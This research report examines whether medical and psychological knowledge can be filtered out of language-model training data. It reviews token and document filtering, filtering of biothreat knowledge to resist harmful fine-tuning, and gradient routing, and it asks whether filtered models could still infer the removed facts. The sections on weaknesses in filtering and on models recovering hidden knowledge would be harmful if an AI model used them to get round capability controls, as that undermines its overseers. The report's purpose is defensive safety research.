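Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They measured the damage to medical knowledge by comparing compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Removal slowed the largest model's learning of medical text about 7,000-fold, meaning that an unfiltered model could predict that text equally well with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents produced a slowdown of only about 30-fold. Both methods worked better on larger models.

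The filtered models scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology and caused no noticeable loss in other subjects. In a separate comparison of 521-million-parameter models, token filtering removed the same amount of medical ability as document filtering but less biology ability.

The models also answered medical questions in their own words. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer, although the paper gives both 10 and 20 as the factor. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so a developer can't easily add one late.

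These are the best results yet for separating two closely related subjects. But Rathi and Radford tested biology as a whole, and the loss could be large for a few diseases even if the average is small. Their classifier also detects text that contains medical knowledge, which they admit is a stand-in for text that makes a model better at medicine. Some very influential passages might not look medical. The nurse who let her patient check the seal on the bag is an example of the same problem in psychology.

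### A filter that removed neurology and kept psychiatry

An appendix to the paper lists what Rathi and Radford counted as medicine, based mostly on the topics in their medical exam questions and on what would be useful in a clinic. The list includes neurology and neurological disorders but explicitly excludes psychiatry, mental illness and psychology. The instructions for this real filter therefore draw a line between neurology and psychiatry, but the filter keeps psychiatry, which a physiology-only filter would remove.

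| Subject | Rathi and Radford's filter | A physiology-only filter |
|---|---|---|
| Human physiology | Removes | Keeps |
| Immunology and pathology | Removes | Keeps |
| Neurological disorders | Removes | Keeps their biology |
| Symptoms and diagnoses | Removes | Keeps bodily symptoms; the treatment of mental ones depends on the standard |
| Psychiatry, mental illness and psychology | Keeps | Removes some or nearly all, depending on the standard |
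| Animal behaviour and cognition | Keeps | Removes under the broad standard, mostly keeps under the narrow one |

The paper doesn't report how this filter's classifier labelled border disorders, and the written definition doesn't settle how it should label them. An invented sentence about a man with epilepsy shows the difficulty: "Two days after his last seizure, he became convinced that his brother had poisoned the water." Under the definition, the filter should remove this sentence because it describes a symptom of a neurological disorder, but should also keep it because it describes mental illness. The mice that lost their memory after receiving patients' antibodies raise the same difficulty, because the experiment is both immunology and animal cognition.

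The experiment therefore shows that a filter's instructions can include such a line, but not whether the filter followed it. Rathi and Radford had no reason to check, since they were interested in the boundary between medicine and biology. Their tests of what the models retained covered biology, other sciences and non-scientific subjects, but did not score psychology separately.

Some of the sample answers suggest that psychological language survived. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a poisoning caused by bacteria, a model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked whether diabetic damage to the eye could be corrected, a model trained with removal went on to discuss therapy and the importance of empathy. These are single answers from small models that also produced much other nonsense, so they prove little. But they are what one might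 expect from a model that had lost the medical meaning of a question and kept the vocabulary of self-help. A physiology-only filter could cause the opposite mistake. For example, a model asked why a frightened patient had pulled out his drip might answer by discussing fluid balance.

### Mixed documents

Rathi and Radford also measured how medical text is spread across their corpus. About 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical according to the autoencoder's labels. Filtering out whole documents would have needlessly removed the other half.

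This counts against any filter based on MeSH headings, because such a filter would also keep or drop whole articles. Articles on border disorders are probably more mixed than the average medical page. For example, a report of the lecanemab trial alternates between amyloid levels and memory ratings throughout.

One drawback of token filtering is that it can make a model worse at distinguishing subjects within medicine. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers using the internal activity of their 61-million-parameter models. It did much worse with token-filtered models than with the unfiltered model or the one trained on filtered documents. Yet the token-filtered models were nearly as good as the unfiltered one at distinguishing medical text from everything else. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model learns to separate words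 it has trained on from words it hasn't, and the unfamiliar words then look much alike.

A filtered system might still recognise mental content as a forbidden subject, which would help an overseer like the one Garrabrant imagined, who treats any thought about people as a warning sign. Rathi and Radford found something similar when they trained models to decline health questions. The model trained with removal declined them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more ordinary requests.

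After broad filtering, "inattentive" and "hallucinating" might both register only as unfamiliar. That would be a problem for medicine, because a doctor needs the difference between them to tell delirium from Parkinson's psychosis. The test used very small models and two broad specialties, so nobody knows whether a larger model would confuse two symptoms in this way.

### A filter for dangerous biology

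In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out a narrower subject and trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters. They were concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often undo that training with little effort. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to find out whether a model that had never learned the dangerous material would be harder to corrupt.

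They targeted knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself, such as facts about viruses and laboratory methods. The filter first searched each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from scientific papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the main corpus, passed without further checks. A trained classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

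On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the word list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, so more than half of its flags were wrong. Even with the classifier, the filter removed an article about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, another about a cancelled basketball tournament, and a study of patients with hepatitis B and liver failure. The study covers the kind of biology that someone studying hepatic encephalopathy would want.

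The filter can accidentally remove documents about a border disorder because of the terms on its list. A published sample of the list includes "memory B cells" and "immunosuppressive therapies". A review of autoimmune encephalitis could easily use both phrases, and the stricter version of the filter would then delete it as a document about biological threats.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens and tested them in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, they gave a model a question with four answers, and it chose one. In the completion test, they gave it only the question and checked which of the four answers it assigned the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either test. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects.

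| Filter used throughout training | Threat knowledge, multiple choice | Threat knowledge, completion | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

Completion scores fell to the level of guessing, while general-knowledge scores dropped by less than two points. Multiple-choice scores stayed well above chance, perhaps because a model can sometimes work out which answer looks right. On the original version of the test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues had already tried to prevent such shortcuts by removing the questions, about a third of the total, that three other models could answer correctly from the choices alone. A test for a leftover model of the mind would need the same precautions.

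The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But when O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer to a question, it could use the passage well. By analogy, a system never trained on psychology might still make good use of a psychology textbook if given one.

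O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the threat-related papers, replacing dangerous facts with false ones, and mixed the results into the training data. This added little to filtering and often increased the filtered models' scores on the threat test. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. This is a reason for caution about rewriting mental passages instead of deleting them, although a neutral paraphrase is different from a deliberate falsehood.

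### Why was this target easier to separate?

A word list for dangerous virology can clear most of the corpus without sending it to the classifier, because the names of virus families and laboratory cell lines rarely appear in other writing. A list of mental terms would have to include "attention", "confusion", "memory" and "fear". Many ordinary documents contain two of those, so nearly everything would go to the classifier.

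The sources of the knowledge differ too. O'Brien and colleagues believe that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the corpus. They think this may explain why, when two other groups filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data, some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise facts, so removing examples of it is less effective.

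If they are right, a physiology-only filter might work for some parts of psychology but not others. The norms for a memory test and a therapist's instructions for treating functional seizures are precise facts from a limited set of publications. But a model could learn from novels, news reports, court records and arguments on internet forums that frightened people refuse help. That knowledge is closer to what Kumar and Garrabrant worried about, and it isn't confined to a small set of documents.

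O'Brien and colleagues also took their definition of what to remove from an earlier project, which had spent over $200,000 on tests and collections of papers about dangerous subjects. They used its biology test as their target, and they say they didn't try to settle where acceptable knowledge ends. Nobody has an equivalent collection for border disorders in which experts have marked what counts as a model of the mind.

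### Confining knowledge to removable parts

With filtering, developers have to decide whether to keep each piece of text before training starts. Another approach is to train the model on all the text but steer the unwanted knowledge into a part of the model that developers can later delete. Cloud and colleagues introduced one version, called gradient routing, in 2024. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed it further in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025).

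Before training, Shilov and colleagues reserve a small share of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject. They then treat three kinds of text differently:

- Text that clearly belongs to the unwanted subject can change only the reserved parameters.
- Text that clearly belongs elsewhere trains the rest of the model while the reserved parameters are switched off.
- Ambiguous or unlabelled text trains the whole model in the normal way.

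After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

The method is interesting for border disorders because the model does some of the sorting itself. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to change that part as well. Shilov and colleagues tested this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the reserved part was deleted, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than one million Spanish tokens.

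A second experiment is closer to medicine. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their model retained less knowledge of biology than the models trained with either filter, and more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the one trained with the strict filter. It had apparently learned from medical articles while storing much of their biology in the part of the model that the researchers deleted.

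A physiology-only filter needs to do something similar in reverse, letting the model learn the biology in an article about dementia while diverting the psychology. The method might even work for the sentence about a patient's ammonia level and her failed subtraction, because nobody would have to label it. But the two halves of that sentence help to predict each other, so the reserved part might absorb both. Developers who deleted that part would then also remove the link between ammonia and thinking.

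The method also required about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance. Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept, since the models were small and the researchers measured only how well they predicted text. A single training run produces two models, one with the unwanted knowledge and one without, so researchers could give both the same questions about delirium or epilepsy and see which answers got worse.

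### Has anyone filtered psychology?

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that filtered a model's training data to remove psychology, social knowledge or theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. Researchers often test language models for this ability, so they would have ways to measure the result.

Two papers on theory of mind point towards such an experiment. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) proposes testing which kinds of training text improve a model's theory of mind. If most of the ability came from fiction and conversation, a developer could filter those out and keep the clinical literature. If case reports contributed a lot, the narrow standard would have to be stricter about them.

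*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses false-belief tests to study OLMo 2, a family of language models. In a typical test, a woman puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and someone moves them to a shelf. The model has to predict where she will look for them. Smaller models did worse on these stories than on ones in which the character's belief was true, while larger models did better on them. According to the paper, establishing its explanation would require training models on data without the standard false-belief tests.

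Even that experiment would remove much less than a physiology-only filter would. It would remove the puzzle about the keys but keep every novel in which a character looks for something in the wrong place.

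## What does each filtering rule keep and remove?

Anyone who wanted to filter psychology out of a medical corpus would first have to choose a rule. There are at least six options:

- Remove by specialty. The filter drops everything from psychiatric and psychological journals, departments and websites.
- Remove by code. The filter drops every record or article with a mental diagnosis code or subject heading.
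- Classify documents. The filter drops every text that a classifier flags for mental content.
- Classify sentences or tokens. The filter removes only the sentences or words that the classifier flags.
- Rewrite in neutral codes. An editor or a program replaces mental terms, so "confused about the date" might become "symptom 14, grade 2".
- Admit only measurements. The corpus contains gene sequences, images, brain recordings and laboratory values, and no prose.

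The table is this report's own analysis, since nobody seems to have tested the six rules side by side. The entries come from reasoning through how each rule would apply to texts about the six disorders.

| Rule | Biology lost | Mental content left in | Disorder that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialty | Studies of genes, receptors and brain scans in psychiatric journals | Nearly everything in neurology, liver and general medical journals | Parkinson's psychosis |
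| Code or heading | Blood tests, scans and treatments of every patient with a mental code | Records where nobody entered the code | Delirium |
| Document classifier | Trials and case reports that mix biology with symptoms | Short passages on motives or persuasion in long biological texts | Dementia |
| Sentence or token classifier | Words and sentences with both kinds of content | Motives and persuasion described in ordinary words | Hepatic encephalopathy (broad standard); autoimmune encephalitis (narrow standard) |
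| Neutral codes | How to recognise each symptom and test for it | The causes and effects of each coded symptom | Epilepsy-related behavioural change |
| Measurements only | Explanations in prose, and the labels that identify who was ill | Traces of mood and cognition in recordings | Delirium |

### Removing whole texts

Filtering by specialty takes little effort, but it does badly on Parkinson's psychosis because so much of the research is outside psychiatry. Ravina and colleagues published their diagnostic criteria in *Movement Disorders*, and the 2014 pimavanserin trial appeared in *The Lancet*. Both papers would stay in the corpus, including their descriptions of hallucinations. The filter would also delete much of the schizophrenia research behind the trial's rating scale. A system trained on the remaining text would learn that the drug lowered a score, but might not learn how researchers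 had checked that the score was reliable.

Researchers already use diagnosis codes to select records. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a project that reconstructs patients' mental health histories from hospital notes, includes an admission if it has at least one code from 290 to 319, the mental disorders chapter of ICD-9 (the edition before ICD-10). A physiology-only filter could use the same rule to delete those admissions instead. The range includes dementia and delirium, so the filter would also delete the physical findings in those records.

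Missing codes are a bigger problem. Sheehan, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing medical patients with delirium*, compared the codes for 3,859 admissions to six Ontario hospitals with trained reviewers' findings from the full charts. The reviewers identified delirium in 992 admissions. Hospital coders had entered a delirium code for only 239 of these, and for six others where the reviewers saw no delirium. A filter that deleted every admission with a delirium code would therefore leave 753 of the 992 (76%) in the corpus, along with their nurses' notes.

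The reviewers' method was also imperfect, with a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 83% in an earlier comparison with doctors' bedside assessments. If those rates applied in Ontario, the true number of admissions with delirium would be about 590, and the codes would still have missed more than half. Adding the encephalopathy codes identified only three more cases.

The missing codes would also distort the biology that the filter keeps. Patients with uncoded delirium were nearly twice as likely to die in hospital as those with a code (17.5% against 9.4%). The filter would therefore delete many of the less deadly cases and keep the deadlier ones without a label.

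A document classifier doesn't depend on hospital coders, but it must keep or drop each text whole. Rathi and Radford's document classifier matched its labels well, with an F1 score of 0.94 on web pages, compared with 0.89 for their token classifier. Although it was good at identifying a document's main subject, it flagged about as much non-medical text as medical text.

A document classifier can't apply the broad standard well to dementia research, because it must either remove the whole report of the lecanemab trial, including the amyloid scans, or keep it with every memory rating. The narrow standard is easier to apply to whole documents, because most trial reports contain little about patients' motives. A classifier could keep the tr reports and remove guides for carers, but it would probably also keep a ten-page case report with one sentence about how a nurse won a patient's trust.

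### The overlap limit

Filtering by token is more precise, but some tokens carry both biology and mental content, such as "confusion" in "her confusion cleared as the antibody level fell". Even a perfect token classifier would therefore either remove some biology or keep some mental content.

Suppose a passage has *b* tokens that carry only biology, *m* that carry only mental content, and *o* that carry both. The filter keeps *k* of the *o* overlapping tokens and removes the rest. The *k* tokens that it keeps leak mental content, and the *o* − *k* that it removes are lost biology. Even if the filter makes no mistakes on the other tokens,

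tokens lost + tokens leaked ≥ (*o* − *k*) + *k* = *o*

Because *k* cancels out, changing the threshold can't reduce the total. It only changes how much of the damage is loss and how much is leakage. The same limit in terms of shares is

(*b* + *o*) × share of biology lost + (*m* + *o*) × share of mental content leaked ≥ *o*

An invented 200-token passage about a patient with hepatic encephalopathy has 110 tokens with only biology, 40 with only mental content, 30 with both and 20 with neither. In total, 140 tokens contain biology and 70 contain mental content. If the filter keeps the 30 tokens with both, it lets through 43% of the tokens with mental content. If it removes them, it loses 21% of the tokens with biology. Keeping half of them would let through 21% of the mental content and lose 11% of the biology.

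The narrow standard counts far fewer tokens as mental. Suppose only 20 tokens in the same passage explain someone's conduct or show how to influence that person, and two of these also carry biology. The filter must either keep those two, letting through 10% of the 20 mental tokens, or remove them, losing 1.4% of the 140 biology tokens.

Larger units make the overlap worse. Suppose the passage consists of ten sentences of 20 tokens each. Three sentences have no mental content, one has no biology, and six have both. Those six sentences contain 55 of the tokens that carry only biology, 25 of the tokens that carry only mental content, and all 30 of the tokens that carry both.

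| Unit and standard | Mental tokens leaked if the filter keeps mixed units | Biology tokens lost if the filter removes mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| Whole passage, broad | 70 of 70 (100%) | 140 of 140 (100%) |
| Sentence, broad | 55 of 70 (79%) | 85 of 140 (61%) |
| Token, broad | 30 of 70 (43%) | 30 of 140 (21%) |
| Token, narrow | 2 of 20 (10%) | 2 of 140 (1.4%) |

These percentages depend on invented counts, so they don't predict what would happen to a real corpus. They also give every token equal weight. In a report of the rifaximin trial, the overlapping words include those that define an episode of hepatic encephalopathy, and losing them would do far more damage than you would expect from a figure of 21%. This is why a token filter fails on hepatic encephalopathy under the broad standard.

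Under the narrow standard, the overlap is small, and the main difficulty is detecting persuasion phrased in ordinary words, as in the encephalitis case with the sealed bag. Any persuasion the classifier missed would be in addition to the overlap limit.

Rathi and Radford recognise a related problem on a larger scale, conceding that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, which has both good and harmful uses. In such cases, they write, developers care mostly about what a model does for its users and less about what it knows.

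### Rewriting symptoms as codes

The overlap limit assumes that the filter either keeps a token unchanged or removes it, but an editor could also replace it. The sentence about the antibody could become "her symptom 14 went from grade 2 to grade 0 as the antibody level fell". A reader could still tell that the treatment worked, and a system could still learn which antibody levels go with which grades.

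This rule suits hepatic encephalopathy best, because doctors already grade the condition with numbers. An editor could delete the descriptions of the grades from a report of the rifaximin trial without changing the result. A hospital could also keep those descriptions outside the AI system. A doctor would examine each patient and enter a grade, and the system would work only with the number.

The system couldn't examine patients or suggest a better test. It also couldn't detect when one code covered two different problems. Grade 2, for example, includes both lethargy and inappropriate behaviour, which might respond to different drugs. More detailed codes would help, but each added detail would reveal more about the symptom.

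Rewriting is safest for symptom names and test scores. Coding an explanation as "She did action 9 because of belief 4" hides the sockets and the microphones, but many such sentences would still show which beliefs lead to which actions. An editor following the narrow standard would therefore have to remove these explanations instead of coding them.

Research on coded hospital data suggests that the links between diseases remain largely intact when the words are removed. Many researchers treat a diagnosis code as a word and a patient's history as a sentence; the review *Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes* covers 84 studies of models trained on such sequences. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a model, Delphi-2M, on the histories of 402,799 people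 in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Each history listed ICD-10 codes with the person's age at first diagnosis, and their sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. The training data contained no medical text, so the code for depression started as an arbitrary symbol, like every other code.

Shmatko and colleagues tested whether the model gave higher risks to people who later received a diagnosis than to people of the same sex and similar age who didn't. It did so in about 76% of pairs, averaged over all the diagnoses, compared with 50% for guessing. For predictions ten years ahead, the figure was 70%. The model predicted dementia about as well as the risk scores doctors use.

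### Can a system learn what a code means?

Delphi-2M represents each code as a list of 120 numbers, and after training, codes from the same ICD-10 chapter mostly had similar lists. The model was not given the chapters, so the grouping came from which diagnoses occurred in the same people. Mental disorders formed a clear group, and having one still affected the predicted risk of others ten years later. *Zero-shot Medical Event Prediction Using a Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2025) reports that its model also placed codes for mental and neurological disorders, including Alzheimer's disease, close together.

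Giving symptoms arbitrary numbers therefore wouldn't hide which ones occur together. But Delphi-2M learned nothing about what depression feels like or how to influence someone who has it. A system that has learned only that symptom 14 tends to occur with symptoms 15 and 16 is far from having a model of the mind.

Ordinary medical records could give the system more help. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AutoMap*, built a program that matches ICD-9 codes to ICD-10 codes without a list of known pairs. The program works in three steps:

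- Within each set of records, it measures how similar the codes are to one another, judging by which codes occur in the same patients.
- It pairs broad groups of diseases that have similar patterns of near and distant neighbours in the two sets. The pattern for heart disease should look much the same whatever numbers the codes have.
- It refines the match down to single codes.

The program's top ten suggestions included the correct code 67% of the time, although ICD-10 has about 68,000 codes. An older method that didn't use the hierarchy of disease groups did so 60% of the time, with much less consistent results. Wu and colleagues also took a model that used diagnosis codes to predict deaths and adapted it to use drug codes instead. The adapted model did better than a new one trained on 100 patients, which suggests that a patient's drug list carries some of the same information as the diagnoses.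 Hospitals have practical reasons to improve these tools. *Representation learning to advance multi-institutional studies with electronic health record data* (2025), for example, uses a related approach to translate local codes from American and French hospitals into a common vocabulary.

Wu and colleagues had help that a filtered system might lack, including published disease hierarchies and the outcomes of 100 patients. A system trained only on coded records would also have no ordinary records to compare with the coded ones. The risk would arise if uncoded clinical notes got through the filter, or if a user gave the system a psychiatry textbook.

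In prose, the words around a code may reveal its meaning without a second set of records. Suppose "symptom 9" stands for fear. A doctor needs to know where the patient was and what she did next to tell a focal seizure from a panic attack. But from hundreds of cases involving lifts, heights and large dogs, the system would learn what brings on symptom 9 and what people do to escape it. If Putnam was right that a mental state consists in its causes and effects, the system would have learned most of what fear is without learning the word.

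An editor could remove those details, but the system would then be less able to distinguish the seizure from the panic attack, so this rule fails for epilepsy-related behavioural change.

Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, tested how much a language model can learn when no symbol has a fixed meaning. In one version, they replaced each character with a random list of numbers that stayed the same throughout a passage but changed for the next one. The model therefore couldn't learn what any particular list stood for and could only use the way symbols repeated and combined.

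After about 500 characters, the model predicted the next character almost as well as an ordinary model. Its perplexity was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for the ordinary model. A perplexity of 3.38 is roughly equivalent to choosing among three or four equally likely characters. Huang and colleagues then trained a small add-on network to translate the model's internal activity into real characters. When they gave the model English in a letter-substitution cipher, the network recovered the key with an average precision of 99.6% by the end of a passage.

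Learning was much slower with a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, because few of them recurred in a short passage. Huang and colleagues proved a related result for an idealised model. If *d* is the number of different symbols and ε is the allowed average gap between its predictions and those of a model that knows the symbols, then a passage of length *T* is long enough when

*T* ≥ *d*/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors

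So the amount of text needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of symbols. A medical rewriting scheme might use only a few hundred codes, keep each one fixed across billions of words, and leave the rest of the text in plain English. This should make the codes easier to learn than Huang and colleagues' symbols. But their add-on network had the correct characters to learn from. A system trained without the word "hallucination" might learn what causes symptom 14 and what relieves it without being able to name it.

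Language models can also fail to read disguised text. *Rashid* (2026) reports that they couldn't decode texts in which each letter stood for another, even with step-by-step instructions. But those models had finished training before they were given the cipher, which disguised every word. A system trained on rewritten medical texts would see the codes throughout training, surrounded by readable words. Huang and colleagues' experiment is therefore the closer comparison, although an experiment with real symptom codes would be much more informative.

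### Training on measurements alone

A corpus of measurements avoids the overlap limit in another way, because it has no words that could carry both kinds of content. Models can learn a good deal from such data without labels. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* describes a common method for brain recordings, in which a model learns to fill in hidden stretches of an EEG from the rest. To do this well, the model has to learn regularities in brain activity, but it doesn't need a description of what the patient was feeling.

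*Sleep EEG foundation models reveal within-stage microstructure that improves health screening* used 11,261 overnight recordings. Its main model was trained without sleep-stage labels and captured more information relevant to health than a similar model trained to predict those stages. But neither model could link patterns in the recordings to a person's mood until the researchers trained it further on outcomes such as mood and cognition.

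The same is true of brain scans. *Predicting categorical and continuous Alzheimer's disease outcomes from a single MRI scan* reports accurate predictions of people's cognitive scores, including scores up to three years after the scan. The models learned from people whose scores were already known. Under the broad standard, the filter would remove those scores, and the scans alone wouldn't show which changes mattered for memory.

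Measurements can contain information about the mind, though it may be faint. *Electrocardiogram Embeddings Beyond Chronological Age for Prediagnostic Cognitive Impairment and Dementia* tested whether heart recordings could identify people who would later develop cognitive impairment or dementia. For patients from a second hospital, the table gives the chance of ranking a future case above someone without the condition.

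| Information used | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Heart recording, with the part that age explains removed | 57.9% |
| Heart recording | 77.4% |
| Age | 80.9% |
| Age and heart recording | 82.5% |

The heart recording was therefore linked to dementia mostly because it reflected the person's age. Even from a much stronger link, a system would learn nothing about why people act as they do. Measurements probably pose the least risk of manipulation among the six kinds of training data.

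A filter that keeps only measurements removes biological knowledge, including explanations of how a drug works and why a researcher ran an experiment. It also removes labels for the disorders that doctors can recognise only by talking to patients. A model trained on unlabelled EEGs might find a group of patients with slow brain rhythms, but it couldn't pick out the ones with delirium without a record of how each patient was thinking.

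A model may also learn how people collected the data instead of learning about disease. Shmatko and colleagues found this in Delphi-2M, even though its data included diagnoses. On average, the model predicted about ten times higher rates of diseases found only in hospital records for people who already had another hospital record. Some of that difference reflects real illness, but some comes from gaps in the UK Biobank's records. A model trained on unlabelled scans could similarly sort patients by scanner or hospital.

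Delphi-2M also generally predicted diseases better than a model that used 67 biomarkers from the UK Biobank, which suggests that past diagnoses often contain information that the available measurements don't. Diabetes was an exception, since a single blood marker predicted it better than Delphi-2M did.

Measurements work best when a test can identify the disorder. An antibody result can identify anti-NMDA-receptor encephalitis, and an amyloid scan can identify Alzheimer's disease as Jack and colleagues define it. In hepatic encephalopathy, the measurements include the ammonia level but not the grade. No measurement can identify which people with Parkinson's have psychosis. In forced normalisation, the EEG of a patient with epilepsy improves as psychosis begins.

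A developer could add a neutral label to each patient's measurements, such as "group A" for those with delirium and "group B" for those without. This would also be a form of rewriting, but a safer one, because no prose would reveal what "group A" meant. Doctors would still have to examine the patients to assign the labels, because existing hospital codes, like those in Ontario, would put most patients with delirium in group B.

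## Could a filtered system work out the missing psychology, and how would one find out?

A label such as "group A" hides what is wrong with a patient only if the system can't work it out from the rest of its training data. Every filter has a similar problem, because a capable system may learn things that none of its training texts state.

### Inferring a fact that no document states

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) raised this concern about censoring dangerous knowledge in *Connecting the Dots*. They asked whether a language model could recover a fact from indirect hints scattered across many documents after every statement of it had been deleted.

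In one experiment, researchers gave five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) meaningless names, such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short texts per city. Each text gave only the distance or direction between the disguised city and a known one, for example that City 50337 was 16,900 km from Sydney. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't get the answer from a close neighbour.

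The models named the disguised city correctly 56% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing among the five cities. When asked to pick a typical food of the city from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%. They did both without writing out any reasoning. The inference seems to have happened during training, because GPT-3.5 essentially failed the task when it had up to 200 of the training texts in its prompt instead of being trained on them.

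In other tasks, models estimated how biased a coin was from the results of individual tosses, and wrote out the rule connecting pairs of numbers. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. But Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to show it where safety was at stake, because that would take much more complex inferences.

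GPT-3.5 had also already read about Paris, France and French food, so it only had to work out which familiar city the label stood for. A system trained on well-filtered text would be more like a model that had never read about Paris. Such a model might place City 50337 on a map but couldn't name a dish eaten there. Even a small amount of psychology left in the text, however, could give the system familiar ideas to connect its other clues to.

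### When does the inference work?

Models readily link facts that occur together. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five language models on facts about invented people. The training data included where each person lived, but the language spoken by only a fifth of them. The models inferred the language of the rest from as few as four examples of each pairing of place and language. They also learned arbitrary pairings, such as a country with a programming language, though less reliably. A medical system could similarly learn from a handful of patients that damage to one brain region goes with a certain symptom, but it could also link the symptom to something irrelevant that those patients had in common.

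Models can sometimes describe a pattern in their own training too. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes work by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained on examples of insecure code could describe its own code as insecure. In another of their experiments, training a model to give 19th-century names for birds made it generally behave as if it were from the 19th century. It must already have learned something about the period, just as the model that identified Paris must already have learned something about the city.

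Models do less well when they have to match an abstract description to behaviour. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained models on descriptions of three invented chatbots, one of which always answered in German. They then asked the models which chatbot had written some sample answers. GPT-4o reliably named only the German-speaking one. It was better at describing the chatbots' behaviour than at identifying them from their answers.

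Models do worst when they have to combine two new facts learned separately. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models could give a person's birthday, or name that person's friend, about 97% of the time. When asked for the birthday of a person's friend, they were right about 1% of the time. Training on combined questions about some of the people raised accuracy to as much as 76% on new questions about those people, but it never helped with anyone else. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, also found that a standard model answered almost no two-step questions of an unfamiliar kind.

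Whether this protects a filtered system depends on where the facts appear. According to *Lessons from studying two hop latent reasoning*, models can combine new facts that occur in the same document or prompt. They can also combine two separately learned facts if they learned one of them in their original training. Texts on border disorders routinely put the drug, the damaged region and the symptom in the same document. Filtering by sentence may not separate them, because *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) suggests that a model can learn a fact from a document even when its two halves are in different sentences.

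The failures also come from models that had to answer immediately. Karmim and colleagues note that developers already get around the problem by having a model write out intermediate steps. A system that first writes down the friend's name can then look up the birthday. This weakness is therefore not a reliable way to keep psychology out of a system that reasons at length.

### What would the six disorders give away?

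No experiment has tried this with medical text. The clues below come from reasoning about what each standard would leave in.

| Disorder | Clue left by the broad standard | Link added by the narrow standard |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia | Doctors scan the frontal lobes of people who move normally | Frontal damage goes with loss of empathy |
| Delirium | Slow brain waves come and go after infection or surgery | Inattention and disorganised thinking come and go together |
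| Autoimmune encephalitis | Antibodies remove the receptors that ketamine blocks | Losing these receptors goes with psychosis and memory loss |
| Parkinson's psychosis | Doctors lower the dose of a dopamine drug although movement gets worse | Dopamine drugs can trigger hallucinations |
| Epilepsy-related behavioural change | Patients stop taking levetiracetam although it controls their seizures | The drug can cause irritability |
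| Hepatic encephalopathy | Doctors treat patients long before coma | Attention and arithmetic often fail before orientation |

Under the broad standard, the main clues are decisions that make no sense without the missing text. If doctors lower the dose of a drug that was helping a patient to move, a system could infer that the drug does some harm that the text never mentions. It could also learn that the harm is more common in older patients or at higher doses. But it could not learn from the filtered text that the harm is seeing people who aren't there.

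The narrow standard gives the system much more to work with. It could learn which brain regions support memory or sympathy, which chemicals disturb them and which symptoms occur together. On Putnam's view of mental states, these links are already pieces of a model of the mind. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025), by Lee, Hwang and colleagues including Borsboom, offers some support for the idea that a system can connect such pieces. The researchers report that language models contain networks of connected symptoms, which are denser in larger models. They consider other explanations, such as pattern matching and the imitation of a character, and think these either fit the data less well or are compatible with their own. But the results don't show that such a network would form without ordinary writing about people.

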